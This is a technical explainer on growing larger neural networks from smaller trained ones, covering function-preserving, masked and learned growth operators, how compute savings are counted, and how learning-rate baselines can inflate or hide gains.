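# Growing Larger Neural Networks from Smaller Trained Ones

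## What it means to grow a network and how savings are counted

Growing a neural network means using the weights of a trained network to set the starting weights of a larger one, then training the larger one further. The aim is to use less computation than training the larger network from random weights would. The smaller network is called the source model, the larger one is the target model, and the rule that turns the source's weights into the target's starting weights is a growth operator. Researchers have proposed growth operators since the late 1980s. A single training run for a leading language model costs millions of dollars, so even a modest saving would be worthwhile. Yet *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) still describes growth as largely absent from production pipelines.

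### Weights, layers and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its own weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Width is the number of neurons in a layer and depth is the number of layers, so width growth adds neurons to layers and depth growth adds layers.

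Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, which every layer then revises by adding to it. If X goes into a layer, X + layer(X) comes out, and the X term is called the residual connection. When layer(X) is zero, X comes out unchanged, so an engineer can insert such layers without changing what the network computes. The lists going into and out of every layer also have the same length, so a copy of layer 3 has the right dimensions to go where layer 20 would.

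*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in a standard transformer as roughly 12 × layers × width², not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. By this count, a model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the number of layers doubles the count, and doubling the width quadruples it.

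During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the correct token. After each batch of text, an optimizer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

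Something has to fill the weights before the first nudge. Developers use small random numbers, largely because neurons that start out identical get identical adjustments and never come apart. They normally do this even when they already have a good smaller model, since its weight matrices have the wrong shape for the larger network. A growth operator gets around the mismatch, and there are several families:

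- Function-preserving operators duplicate neurons or insert inert layers, so that the target gives exactly the source's outputs before any further training.
- Learned operators use a short optimization to find a linear map from the small weight matrices to the large ones.
- Layer stacking copies the trained layers and places the copies on top of one another, which does change the outputs.
- Upcycling copies or splits the layers of a finished model into the "experts" of a mixture of experts, a network that runs only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

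Two numbers describe any growth step. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), a comparison of growth methods for language models, calls them the growth factor and the growth timing. The growth factor, g, is the target's parameter count divided by the source's, and the growth timing is the number of tokens the source has trained on when it is grown.

### From cascade-correlation to Net2Net

In 1989, Fahlman and Lebiere's *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* described an early method for growing a network one neuron at a time. They attributed slow training to all the weights changing at once, which makes each neuron adapt to a moving target. Their method starts with no neurons between input and output. It trains the output weights until the error stops falling, then trains a pool of candidate neurons, not yet connected to the output, to track the remaining error. It adds the best candidate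 to the network, permanently freezes that neuron's incoming weights, and repeats the cycle.

Their main test required a network to separate 194 points lying on two interlocking spirals. Cascade-correlation needed 1,700 passes through the data on average, against 8,000 for the best earlier result, roughly a factor of 5. Many of those passes ran on a network well below its final size, and none needed the backward half of the usual calculation, so the difference in multiply-and-add steps was larger, at 19 million against 438 million, or a factor of 23. The size of the saving therefore depends on the unit counted, which has remained a problem in the literature on growing networks.

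Other researchers in the late 1980s added neurons within a single layer. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes the work that followed. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues built generative networks layer by layer, copying weights into each new layer so that the model's probability distribution stayed the same. In 2008 Gutstein and colleagues added new layers on top of frozen old ones. Around 2014 several groups used smaller image networks to help train deeper ones, with up to 19 layers, because they found deep networks hard to train otherwise.

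Chen and colleagues trained considerably deeper networks without that help and wanted growth only for speed. They pointed out that experimenters train many models in succession, each from scratch and for as long as a month, and called this wasteful. With the older growth methods, the network also performed poorly for a while after every addition, and frozen parts could not adapt to new ones. Net2Net lets every weight keep training and starts the larger network from the function the smaller one had learned.

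### Counting the compute

The usual estimate of training cost comes from Kaplan and colleagues. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 2N operations for N parameters. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this with a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher, so the two are close enough for judging claims that growing a network saves 30% or 50%, though perhaps not claims that it saves 5%.

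The same study is the source of the rule that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. By this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The ratio is approximate. Another fit in the same paper gives 27 billion tokens for that model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the rule as an empirical calibration rather than a direct result of the fitted equations. Developers also exceed the ratio on purpose, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. Meta heavily overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by this standard, using 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

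Now for an invented example. A laboratory has a source model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and grows it to 2 billion parameters. Trained from scratch, the larger model would take 40 billion tokens to reach some target loss. Suppose the grown one gets there in 28 billion. In units of 10²⁰ operations:

| | Source's training excluded | Source's training included |
|---|---|---|
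| Source model, 1B parameters × 20B tokens | 0 | 1.20 |
| Grown target, 2B parameters × 28B tokens | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Total with growth | 3.36 | 4.56 |
| Training from scratch, 2B parameters × 40B tokens | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Saving | 30% | 5% |
| Speedup | 43% | 5.3% |

The training is the same in both columns. If the grown model had needed 32 billion tokens, the left column would still show a 20% saving, but the right column would show a 5% loss.

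Which column is right depends on why the source model exists. If the laboratory trained it last year as a product, its compute is already spent and can fairly be left out, which is called sunk cost accounting. If the laboratory trained it only to grow it, its compute should be counted. When source and target both train at the same number of tokens per parameter, the source uses 1/g² of the baseline's compute, which is a quarter for a doubling in size and a sixteenth for g = 4. A shorter source run reduces this fraction further. *Stacking Your Transformers* counts the source's compute throughout, but its large experiments grew models fourfold from sources trained on just 10 billion tokens. That compute is equivalent to training the target on 2.5 billion tokens, less than 1% of a 300-billion-token run, so the choice of column hardly matters for those experiments.

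Counting the compute used to train the source can matter a great deal in other cases. Mallik and colleagues assume that someone else has already trained the source, which is reasonable for a model downloaded from the internet. In an appendix, they redo one analysis, for a target of 287 million parameters, with the source's training included. At the two largest of eight compute budgets, no growth factor then beats training from scratch. With the source's training left out, growth was better up to a factor of about 4.6 or 5.

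The last two rows of the table need care as well, because papers quote one or the other. The speedup s is the baseline's compute divided by the compute used, minus one. The saving is the share of the baseline's compute avoided. Since the compute used is 1/(1 + s) of the baseline,

saving = 1 − 1/(1 + s) = s/(1 + s).

A speedup of 50% is a saving of 33%, and it takes a speedup of 100% to save half. *Stacking Your Transformers* is best known for reporting a 54.6% speedup for a model of 7 billion parameters. The model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that the baseline reached in 300 billion, which is a saving of 35%.

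### How a baseline can create or erase a gain

A measured saving is only as reliable as the run it is compared with, and a poorly chosen learning-rate schedule is the easiest way to spoil that run. Developers raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it over the rest of the run, often along a cosine curve. Much of the late improvement in loss comes from lowering the rate. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the best result at any step count always comes from the run whose cosine curve ends at that step. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the planned schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run.

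In the invented example, the baseline's learning rate schedule ends at 40 billion tokens. Suppose the grown run finishes at 28 billion, with its learning rate fully decayed, and someone compares its loss with the baseline's at the same point. The baseline's learning rate is still about a fifth of its peak, if the curve decays to zero. The grown model seems better, but the difference in schedules may explain part or all of the gap. A fair test retrains the baseline with a schedule that ends when it has used as much compute as the grown model, which is 28 billion tokens if the source model's training is not counted and 38 billion if it is.

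In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this kind of comparison in four of the papers whose methods they retested, including the original one on layer stacking. When they gave every method a fixed time budget and a schedule that ended when the budget did, stacking still had a lower training loss, but its lead had almost disappeared by 24 hours on one graphics processor. Careful groups make similar mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all its runs, which made short training look worse than it was and helped push the field toward models that were too large for their data.

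The final value of the learning rate may matter as much as the timing. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 610 million parameters with the rate falling in a straight line to zero. It reached a lower loss at 80 tokens per parameter than the same model did at 200 when the rate stopped at a tenth of its peak, as is common practice. That is a saving of 60%, or a speedup of 150%, without any growth. Hoffmann and colleagues had found little difference between the two end points and slightly preferred the tenth. The results may be compatible, since Bergsma's team reports that the benefit increases with the amount of data and depends on a well-chosen peak rate. Either way, a growth paper with a poorly tuned baseline could report a large speedup that a better schedule would have achieved without growth.

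The error can also make growth look worse than it is, if the grown model is the one stopped halfway through its learning-rate schedule. *Stacking Your Transformers* lists unfinished schedules among its limitations. The team planned long runs but stopped them when more urgent jobs needed the machines. Its curves therefore compare two runs that both stopped early, and the gap between them could have been larger or smaller if both had finished.

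The percentage saved can also depend on the token budget. Suppose growth gives the target a head start worth a fixed number of tokens, 12 billion in the example. That saves 30% against a baseline of 40 billion tokens. Against 400 billion it saves 3%, or only half a percent once the source's training is counted. If growth instead made every later token more productive, the percentage would not shrink in longer runs. Mallik and colleagues find that gains shrink as the budget rises, which looks more like a head start, so a result at 20 tokens per parameter cannot be assumed to hold for an overtrained model.

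Operation counts also don't measure training time. Kaddour and colleagues note that they leave out memory access, communication between chips and how much of the work can run in parallel. They prefer to multiply the number of training steps by the time one step takes on a fixed reference machine. The distinction is a detail for a laboratory that pays by the chip-hour, but it becomes important when the goal is to save time.

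Two questions remain. The first is how much compute growing a network saves compared with a properly trained baseline, and at which growth factors and token budgets. The second is whether that saving would shorten the successor-training cycle, the time from deciding on a new model to having it ready to use. The second question matters most for an AI system that does AI research and trains its own replacement, because such a system can always serve as the source model.

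## Function-preserving operators and their limits

With a function-preserving operator, the larger network starts training at the source network's loss instead of the much higher loss of a randomly initialized network. An engineer can also check with algebra, before using any compute, that the two networks' outputs match for every input. Net2Net has two such operators, one for width and one for depth.

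### Copying neurons and inserting identity layers

For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3, and the second has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weight 4. Each applies the rectifier, a nonlinear function that replaces negative sums with zero. For the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons produce 4 and 3, so the output is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24.

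To widen the hidden layer, Chen and colleagues copy a neuron together with its incoming weights. Copying the second neuron in the example gives three hidden values: 4, 3 and 3. With outgoing weights of 3, 4 and 4, the output would rise to 36, so the operator divides the copied neuron's outgoing weight by the number of copies. The weights become 3, 2 and 2, and the output is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24, as before. This works for any input because the two copies always produce the same value h, and 2h + 2h = 4h.

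In general, suppose a layer grows from n neurons to q. The first n positions keep their old neurons, and each new position j receives a copy of an old neuron, g(j), drawn at random. If W holds the incoming weights and V the outgoing ones, the new weights are

W′(k, j) = W(k, g(j)) and V′(j, m) = V(g(j), m) / c(j),

where c(j) counts all the neurons in the widened layer that are identical to g(j), including the original. When two neighbouring layers both widen, the matrix between them needs both changes.

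The deepening operator inserts a new layer whose weight matrix is the identity, so that each neuron passes on the value of the neuron below it. The new layer still applies its nonlinear function, so that function must leave its own outputs unchanged. The rectifier does, because it keeps any number that is zero or positive as it is. The logistic sigmoid, once the standard choice, turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into 0.62, so the operator doesn't work with it. Batch normalization also changes the values, because it rescales each neuron's values using statistics from the current batch. Chen and colleagues had to run training data through the network, measure those statistics and set the new layer's scale and offset to undo the rescaling.

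### Net2Net on ImageNet

The experiments used Inception, a Google network for classifying photographs, and the ImageNet collection of labelled images. For the widening test, Chen and colleagues trained a source network with about 55% of the usual channels (the counterpart of neurons in an image network) in each Inception module, so most layers had about 30% of the usual number of weights. They grew this source to standard size and compared it with a standard network trained from scratch and with a network grown using random weights in the new positions.

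The grown network reached its final validation accuracy after about 3 million minibatches, while a network trained from scratch took about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. This is a 40% saving, not counting the source network's training. If the source network also trained for 5 million minibatches, each using 30% as much compute, the total rises to the equivalent of 4.5 million and the saving falls to 10%. Starting as a copy of a smaller network did not reduce the grown network's final accuracy.

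The deepened network also reached good accuracy much sooner than one started from random weights. The team then grew the standard network beyond its usual size. A version with eight extra layers in every Inception module reached 78.5% accuracy on the validation images, a record at the time. This result is limited evidence that growth reduces training, because the team lacked the time and machines to train the enlarged networks from scratch and compared them with the standard-sized network instead. OpenAI later used the same kind of growth on OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2.

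### Why exact copies stay identical

The widening operator has a flaw that shows up only once training resumes. In the three-neuron network, call the outgoing weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ and the incoming weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, so that the output is

y = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + v₃φ(w₃·x),

where φ is the rectifier. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with y. By the chain rule, the gradients for neuron i are

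∂L/∂vᵢ = δ φ(wᵢ·x) and ∂L/∂wᵢ = δ vᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x.

Neurons 2 and 3 have the same w and the same v, so every term on the right is the same for both. Suppose the correct output is 20 and the loss is half the squared error, so δ = 24 − 20 = 4. Both outgoing weights then have a gradient of 4 × 3 = 12, and both sets of incoming weights have a gradient of 4 × 2 × (2, 1) = (16, 8). With a learning rate of 0.01, both outgoing weights move from 2 to 1.88 and both sets of incoming weights move from (2, −1) to (1.84, −1.08). The neurons are still identical, so every later step will also change them by the same amounts, and the network with three neurons will only be able to compute what two could.

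A different optimizer doesn't help. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, and these averages are also identical for identical neurons unless the operator resets one set. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same coupling under AdamW, a variant of Adam, and under Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at once.

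To address this problem, Chen and colleagues recommended adding a little random noise to the copies, though the target then matches the source only approximately. Mallik and colleagues describe the same option for transformers. Chen and colleagues say the noise is unnecessary if training uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Dropout will often switch off one copy and not the other, so they receive different gradients.

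*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) separates the copies while preserving the output exactly. It gives them unequal outgoing weights, which here must add up to 4. With weights of 1 and 3, the output is still 12 + 3 + 9 = 24. The gradients for the incoming weights are now 4 × 1 × (2, 1) = (8, 4) for one copy and 4 × 3 × (2, 1) = (24, 12) for the other, so under plain gradient descent the copies' incoming weights differ after the first step.

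The two copies separate more slowly under Adam. Adam divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which cancels any constant ratio between the copies' gradients, such as 1 to 3. Their incoming weights begin to differ only as training changes the ratio between their outgoing weights. Splitting every outgoing weight randomly, for example into 2 + η and 2 − η with a new η for each weight, avoids most of this delay because the ratio between the gradients then varies from one training example to the next. *Scaling Smart* (Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes such a split as an option in HyperCloning, a method for widening language models.

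The problem may matter less in real training than the algebra suggests. Samragh and colleagues mostly used exact copies without noise, and measured how similar the copied halves of each weight matrix remained. The similarity started at 1 and fell in most layers during training. By the end, the matrices had about as many independent directions as those of a network trained from scratch. They suggest dropout as the likely reason.

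A small experiment in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (Unlu, 2026) fits that explanation. Unlu doubled the width of an 8.5-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories and compared several ways of filling the new half. When training resumed with dropout and shuffled data, exact copies had the lowest loss over 128 steps in all three comparisons. Without dropout and with the data in a fixed order, exact copies had higher loss in all three than a version that placed the source model in one half of the width and left the other half inactive at first. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two conditions differ in data order as well as dropout, and 128 steps is a very short run. It does imply that a laboratory training without dropout should be more careful about exact copies.

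### Fitting copies into a transformer

*bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) applied Net2Net's widening rule to transformers, chiefly BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. Several parts of the transformer architecture complicate widening. For example, every layer adds its output to the same running list of numbers, so each position in the widened list must copy the same original position in every layer. bert2BERT therefore chooses once which positions to copy and uses that choice throughout the network.

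Attention heads determine how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. For each pair of tokens, a head computes a list of numbers called a query from one token and a list called a key from the other. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of each list, to get a score. If growth copies every entry in both lists, the sum doubles but the divisor grows only by a factor of √2, so every score is √2 times too large. HyperCloning corrects this by multiplying the query weights by 1/√2. bert2BERT and LEMON avoid the problem by copying whole heads, which leaves d unchanged, and dividing the outgoing weights among the copies as they would for neurons.

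Layer normalization is harder to accommodate. It takes the list of numbers for a token, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The list (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). Copying both entries gives (1, 3, 1, 3), which has the same mean and standard deviation, so the normalized values don't change. Copying only the second gives (1, 3, 3), which normalizes to roughly (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71). Copying alone can therefore preserve the network's function when the width doubles, but not when it grows by half, as from 512 to 768.

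The starting losses in bert2BERT agree with this. Doubling the width from 384 to 768 left the loss at 1.89. Widening from 512 to 768 raised it from 1.67 to 1.70, an increase the team considered too small to matter. A randomly initialized model started at about 10.4.

LEMON solves this problem by filling the extra positions with the average of the existing entries. The list (1, 3) becomes (1, 3, 2), which still has a mean of 2, and normalization turns it into (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Multiplying by √(2/3), which the operator builds into the layer's learned scale, gives (−1, 1, 0). This restores the original normalized values, and the zero in the extra position has no effect on the next layer.

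Many language models also use the same table of weights to turn tokens into numbers at the input and to score candidate tokens at the output. If growth doubles the width by copying, the input needs plain copies of the table's entries, but the output needs entries half as large because it adds up over both copies. One table can't hold both sets of values, so Unlu gives the widened model two separate tables. LEMON's method avoids this conflict when growing the width from 512 to 768, because the final normalization puts zeros in the extra positions and the table's entries there don't affect the scores.

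To add depth, LEMON places each new layer next to the one it came from and initializes it to add nothing to the residual stream. bert2BERT stacks copies of the widened layers, which does not preserve the function. HyperCloning does not change depth.

Papers on all three methods report large savings without counting the source model's training. The table below gives the figures for bert2BERT and LEMON. Its last column estimates the savings that would remain after counting that training, assuming the source trained on as much data as the baseline and taking the parameter count as 12 × layers × width². The sources may have trained on more or less data, so the column is only a guide to how much their training reduces the savings.

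| Method and model | Source → target (layers × width) | Reported saving | Saving with source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT, near-exact copies, BERT | 12 × 512 → 12 × 768 | 30.4% | −14% |
| bert2BERT, full method, BERT | 12 × 512 → 12 × 768 | 45.2% | 1% |
| bert2BERT, full method, BERT | 6 × 512 → 12 × 768 | 23.9% | 2% |
| bert2BERT, GPT | 12 × 512 → 12 × 768 | 47% | 3% |
| LEMON, image transformer | 6 × 384 → 12 × 768 | 56.7% | 44% |
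| LEMON, image transformer | 6 × 512 → 12 × 768 | 56.7% | 34% |
| LEMON, BERT | 6 × 384 → 12 × 768 | 25.5% | 13% |
| LEMON, BERT | 6 × 512 → 12 × 768 | 33.2% | 11% |

The bert2BERT savings nearly disappear in the last column because most of its source models were almost half the size of the target. Its full method for BERT also includes a training technique that has little to do with growth. For the first 5 of 40 passes through the data, it trains randomly chosen lower portions of the network, which takes less compute than training the whole network. Without this technique, the saving in the second row is 38.4%.

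LEMON's savings hold up better because its source models were smaller. In the image experiments, the grown network matched the baseline's accuracy after 130 passes through the data instead of 300. Wang and colleagues retrained the baseline with the grown model's faster learning-rate schedule, and it still did worse than the grown model. bert2BERT's initializations did worse than training from scratch in the same experiments, but a competing team ran that comparison, on a kind of model that bert2BERT's designers had not tested.

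The most striking results come from HyperCloning, which Samragh and colleagues used to widen three open language models to between 1.3 and 2.9 billion parameters. The grown models reached the baseline's final accuracy, averaged over ten tasks, 2.2 to 4 times faster. But the largest was grown from OLMo-1B, and training OLMo-1B on 2.4 trillion tokens had taken more than three times as much compute as training the 2.9-billion-parameter baseline on about 250 billion. Although a team that downloads OLMo-1B avoids that compute, much of the advantage may still come from the extra data rather than from the growth operator.

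### Starting new parts at zero

Besides copying existing neurons, we can preserve the output by giving a new neuron an outgoing weight of zero, whatever its incoming weights are. In the original two-neuron example, we could add a neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0. For the input (2, 1), the new neuron produces 2, but the network's output is still 24.

By the earlier formulas, the outgoing weight has a gradient of 4 × 2 = 8, so it moves away from zero at the first step. The incoming weights have a gradient of zero at that step, because their formula multiplies by the outgoing weight, which is still zero, but they start to learn at the next step. Random incoming weights also make the new neurons differ from the start, which removes the symmetry problem. If the incoming and outgoing weights are all set to zero, both gradients are zero and the neuron never learns.

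Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, worked this idea out for every dimension of a transformer. They define six expansions, which can be combined freely:

- more neurons inside each layer's feed-forward part
- more attention heads
- longer outputs from each head
- longer queries and keys
- a longer running list between layers
- more layers

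Each operator comes with a proof that the outputs stay exactly the same if certain new weights start at zero. For example, a new layer needs zeros only in the final matrices of its attention and feed-forward parts and in the last bias. The residual connection then passes the layer's input through unchanged.

Padding with zeros also requires corrections, which differ from those for copying. Lengthening a key with zeros leaves its product with the query unchanged while the divisor √d grows, so the scores come out too small. Gesmundo and Maile scale the key weights up to compensate, whereas HyperCloning, which uses copies, scales the query weights down. Gesmundo and Maile also adjust RMSNorm, a simpler normalization used in many recent language models, which divides a list by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. Padding the list with zeros from length h to length H multiplies the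 root mean square by √(h/H), so their operator multiplies the layer's learned scale by the same factor.

New neurons can also cancel one another. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, adds them in pairs with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, such as 5 and −5. Each pair initially contributes nothing to the network's output, and none of the new weights has to be zero. The two neurons become different at the first training step because their incoming weights receive opposite gradients. Painter tested the method on small image networks, where it performed about as well as Net2Net. Reviewers questioned how well the networks performed overall.

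A mask is more flexible still. It multiplies the output of each new part by a number that starts at zero, so the part can have any weights at all. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) uses masks for every dimension of growth, on BERT and GPT-2. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LOIRE*, apply a similar gate to depth. They insert a copy of a layer after the original and compute

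λ × input + (1 − λ) × layer(input).

At λ = 1 the copy has no effect and receives no gradient, so it can learn only as λ falls towards zero. Han and colleagues report an average saving of 29% when models grow while taking in new kinds of text. Their system also trains each grown model to imitate its predecessors, so the saving can't be attributed to the gate alone.

### What an equal starting loss is worth

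The proofs show only that the source and target have equal outputs, and so equal losses, before the first update. Whether the target then trains faster than a random network, or than a network grown in some other way, depends on the gradients. These can differ between networks with identical outputs, as the example with outgoing weights of 2 and 2 versus 1 and 3 showed. Gesmundo and Maile claim only that the outputs are preserved and leave the effect on training to later work.

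In Net2Net, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens made the stronger argument that if the target starts out performing as well as the source, and every training step improves it, the target must end up better than the source. The logic is sound, but the early steps often make the network worse. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy drop soon after growth, while the learning rate was still rising, and the drop was larger at higher learning rates. Samragh and colleagues saw their grown OLMo model lose some accuracy at the start of training before recovering.

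A lower learning rate would protect more of what the source model had learned, and Net2Net recommended starting at about a tenth of the source's initial rate. Wang and colleagues tried that and found a lower training loss but worse accuracy on new images. They advise using the full rate and lowering it sooner than usual, even though this gives up some of the performance that the operator preserved.

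Exact operators also differ in how much they help training, even though they start from the same loss. Samragh and colleagues doubled the width of a Pythia model in four ways, all of which preserve the function. One way is to fill the larger weight matrix with halved copies of the original. The simplest alternative is to put two full copies on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal version helped least, and the halved copies, with or without noise, helped most. In the masked-growth experiments, random new weights could do better than Net2Net's copies.

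Operators that preserve less of the source's function can save more compute. One version of bert2BERT fills part of each widened layer with weights from the layer above. It started with a higher loss than both the near-exact copies and a method that pads the source's matrices with random numbers. Yet it saved 38.4% of the baseline's compute, compared with 30.4% for the near-exact copies and 12.2% for random padding. The bert2BERT paper suggests that weights from another layer break the symmetry between copies and carry useful information. Layer stacking departs further from the source's function and still does well in controlled comparisons.

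Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal in a larger model, a mixture of experts with 2.5 billion parameters. They doubled the width inside its experts halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens. They tried five combinations of copied, random and zero weights, each with and without rescaling the weights to keep the typical size of the layer's outputs unchanged. In all five, the unscaled weights caused a smaller jump in loss at the moment of growth but ended with a higher loss.

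A short trial may therefore be a better basis for choosing an operator than the loss at the moment of growth. Unlu trained each candidate for 16 steps and measured how far its predictions had moved from the source's. Across the completed comparisons, this was the most reliable predictor of the best candidate among those that needed little compute. It still failed to identify the best candidate in the longer runs without dropout, where the exact copies led at 16 steps but had fallen behind by 128.

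## Learned growth operators

The operators described so far follow fixed rules, such as copying a neuron and halving its outgoing weights. A learned operator uses a brief optimization to choose the numbers in its rule. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, LiGO ("linear growth operator").

### Growth as one large matrix

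When an operator copies, halves or stacks, every weight it gives the target is a source weight multiplied by some number. If θ lists all the source's weights and θ′ all the target's, any such operator is a matrix M with

θ′ = Mθ.

More generally, each target weight can be a linear combination of source weights. LiGO searches for a matrix M of coefficients that gives the target network a low training loss.

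M needs an entry for each pair of target and source weights. In the main experiment, the team grew BERT-Small (6 layers, width 512) into BERT-Base (12 layers, width 768). Even if each layer had just one square matrix (a real transformer layer has the equivalent of twelve), the source would have 1.6 million weights and the target 7.1 million, so M would have 11 trillion entries. LiGO therefore restricts M. It widens each source layer separately, then combines the widened layers to form the target's layers.

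To widen a layer with weight matrix W, LiGO computes

W′ = B W Aᵀ.

Each row of W holds one neuron's incoming weights. B makes new rows from weighted sums of the old rows, and A does the same for columns. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and must grow to three rows and three columns. If B has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), then BW has rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 4), so the second neuron has a copy. If A has rows (1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, ½), the second column splits evenly in two, and W′ has rows (1, 1, 1), (3, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 2). These choices of A and B give Net2Net's widening rule for the case where the layer below has also copied its second neuron.

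A learned B can contain other numbers. If its last row were (0.3, 0.7), the new neuron would have weights 0.3 × (1, 2) + 0.7 × (3, 4) = (2.4, 3.4) before the columns are split. It would not be an exact copy of another neuron, so the symmetry problem would not arise.

The product B W Aᵀ corresponds to M = A ⊗ B, a Kronecker product that replaces each entry a of A with the block aB. Two 3 × 2 matrices, with 12 numbers in total, replace a 9 × 4 matrix with 36, but every row of the new matrix then has to use the same blends of columns.

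For depth, each target layer is a weighted sum of the widened source layers:

target layer i = Σⱼ w(i, j) × widened layer j.

With two source layers and four target layers, w has four rows. The rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) stack the layers in the order 1, 2, 1, 2. The rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) repeat each layer in place, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2. A learned w could instead make a target layer from 60% of one source layer and 40% of the other.

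The table below counts the free numbers in the map at each stage of simplification, again with one square matrix per layer.

| Form of the map | 2 layers × 2 → 4 layers × 3 | 6 layers × 512 → 12 layers × 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted M | 288 | 11 trillion |
| Separate width and depth maps | 144 | 928 billion |
| LiGO's A, B and w | 32 | 4.7 million |

In the small example, each of the two source layers has its own A and B with 6 entries each, for a total of 24, and w has 8 entries.

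A transformer allows more sharing because its residual stream has to widen in the same way in every layer. LiGO learns one map for widening the embedding table and reuses it for every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. When layers share A and B, a matrix grown from width 512 to 768 starts with rank at most 512, as it does with plain copying, and later training has to supply the rest.

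Some operators are outside this family. One version of bert2BERT fills only part of a widened layer with weights from the layer above. This requires different mixtures of layers for different rows, but LiGO's w applies one mixture to the whole matrix. Padding with random numbers is also outside the family, because the padding doesn't come from the source.

### Fitting the map

The team fitted the map by adjusting A, B and w with gradient descent while keeping the source's weights fixed. They used the map to build the target from those weights and ran ordinary training data through the target. After 100 steps, they computed θ′, discarded the map and trained all the target's weights as usual. The fitting took less than 0.1% of the compute needed to train BERT-Base from scratch.

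Fitting for 10,000 steps lowered the saving from 44.7% to 38.9%, because the extra computation barely reduced the training that followed. The target model still needed 214,000 steps of ordinary training to match the baseline, compared with 215,000 after up to 1,000 fitting steps.

The fitted map produces a usable model before ordinary training begins. An image classifier grown this way started at 72% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81% for one fully trained from scratch. A BERT-Base grown with the fitted map and then fine-tuned without further pretraining averaged 81.0 on seven language tasks. The smaller source model averaged 80.4, and a BERT-Base trained from scratch averaged 82.3.

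### LiGO's savings and the cost of the source

With LiGO, BERT-Base reached the final loss of a 400,000-step baseline using 44.7% less compute and 40.7% less time. In the same tests, layer stacking saved 34.1% of the compute, a staged variant of stacking saved 34.9%, and bert2BERT saved 29.0%. Training the larger model to imitate the smaller one used 5.7% more compute than the baseline. LiGO saved 47.2% of the compute on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a different training recipe. It saved only 22.5% on GPT2-Medium, a 345-million-parameter model grown from the 117-million-parameter GPT2-Base.

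Wang, Panda and colleagues included the compute used to fit the map in these figures, but not the compute used to train the source. The last column below adds an estimate of the source's training compute, based on a parameter count of 12 × layers × width² and BERT-Small's 220,000 training steps. For the other sources, the estimate assumes as much training data as the baseline used. DeiT-S and DeiT-B are image transformers.

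| Source → target | Reported saving | Saving with source counted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small → BERT-Base | 44.7% | 32% |
| BERT-Small, stopped at 50,000 steps → BERT-Base | 35.2% | 32% |
| BERT-Small → BERT-Large | 30.3% | 27% |
| BERT-Base → BERT-Large | 45.2% | 17% |
| GPT2-Base → GPT2-Medium | 22.5% | −6% |
| DeiT-S → DeiT-B | 55.4% | 30% |

The first two rows give the same result, so BERT-Small's last 170,000 training steps saved about as much compute as they used. For BERT-Large, BERT-Base is the better source if it already exists, but a laboratory that had to train the source first would save more with BERT-Small. The GPT-2 saving disappears if its source trained for as long as the baseline.

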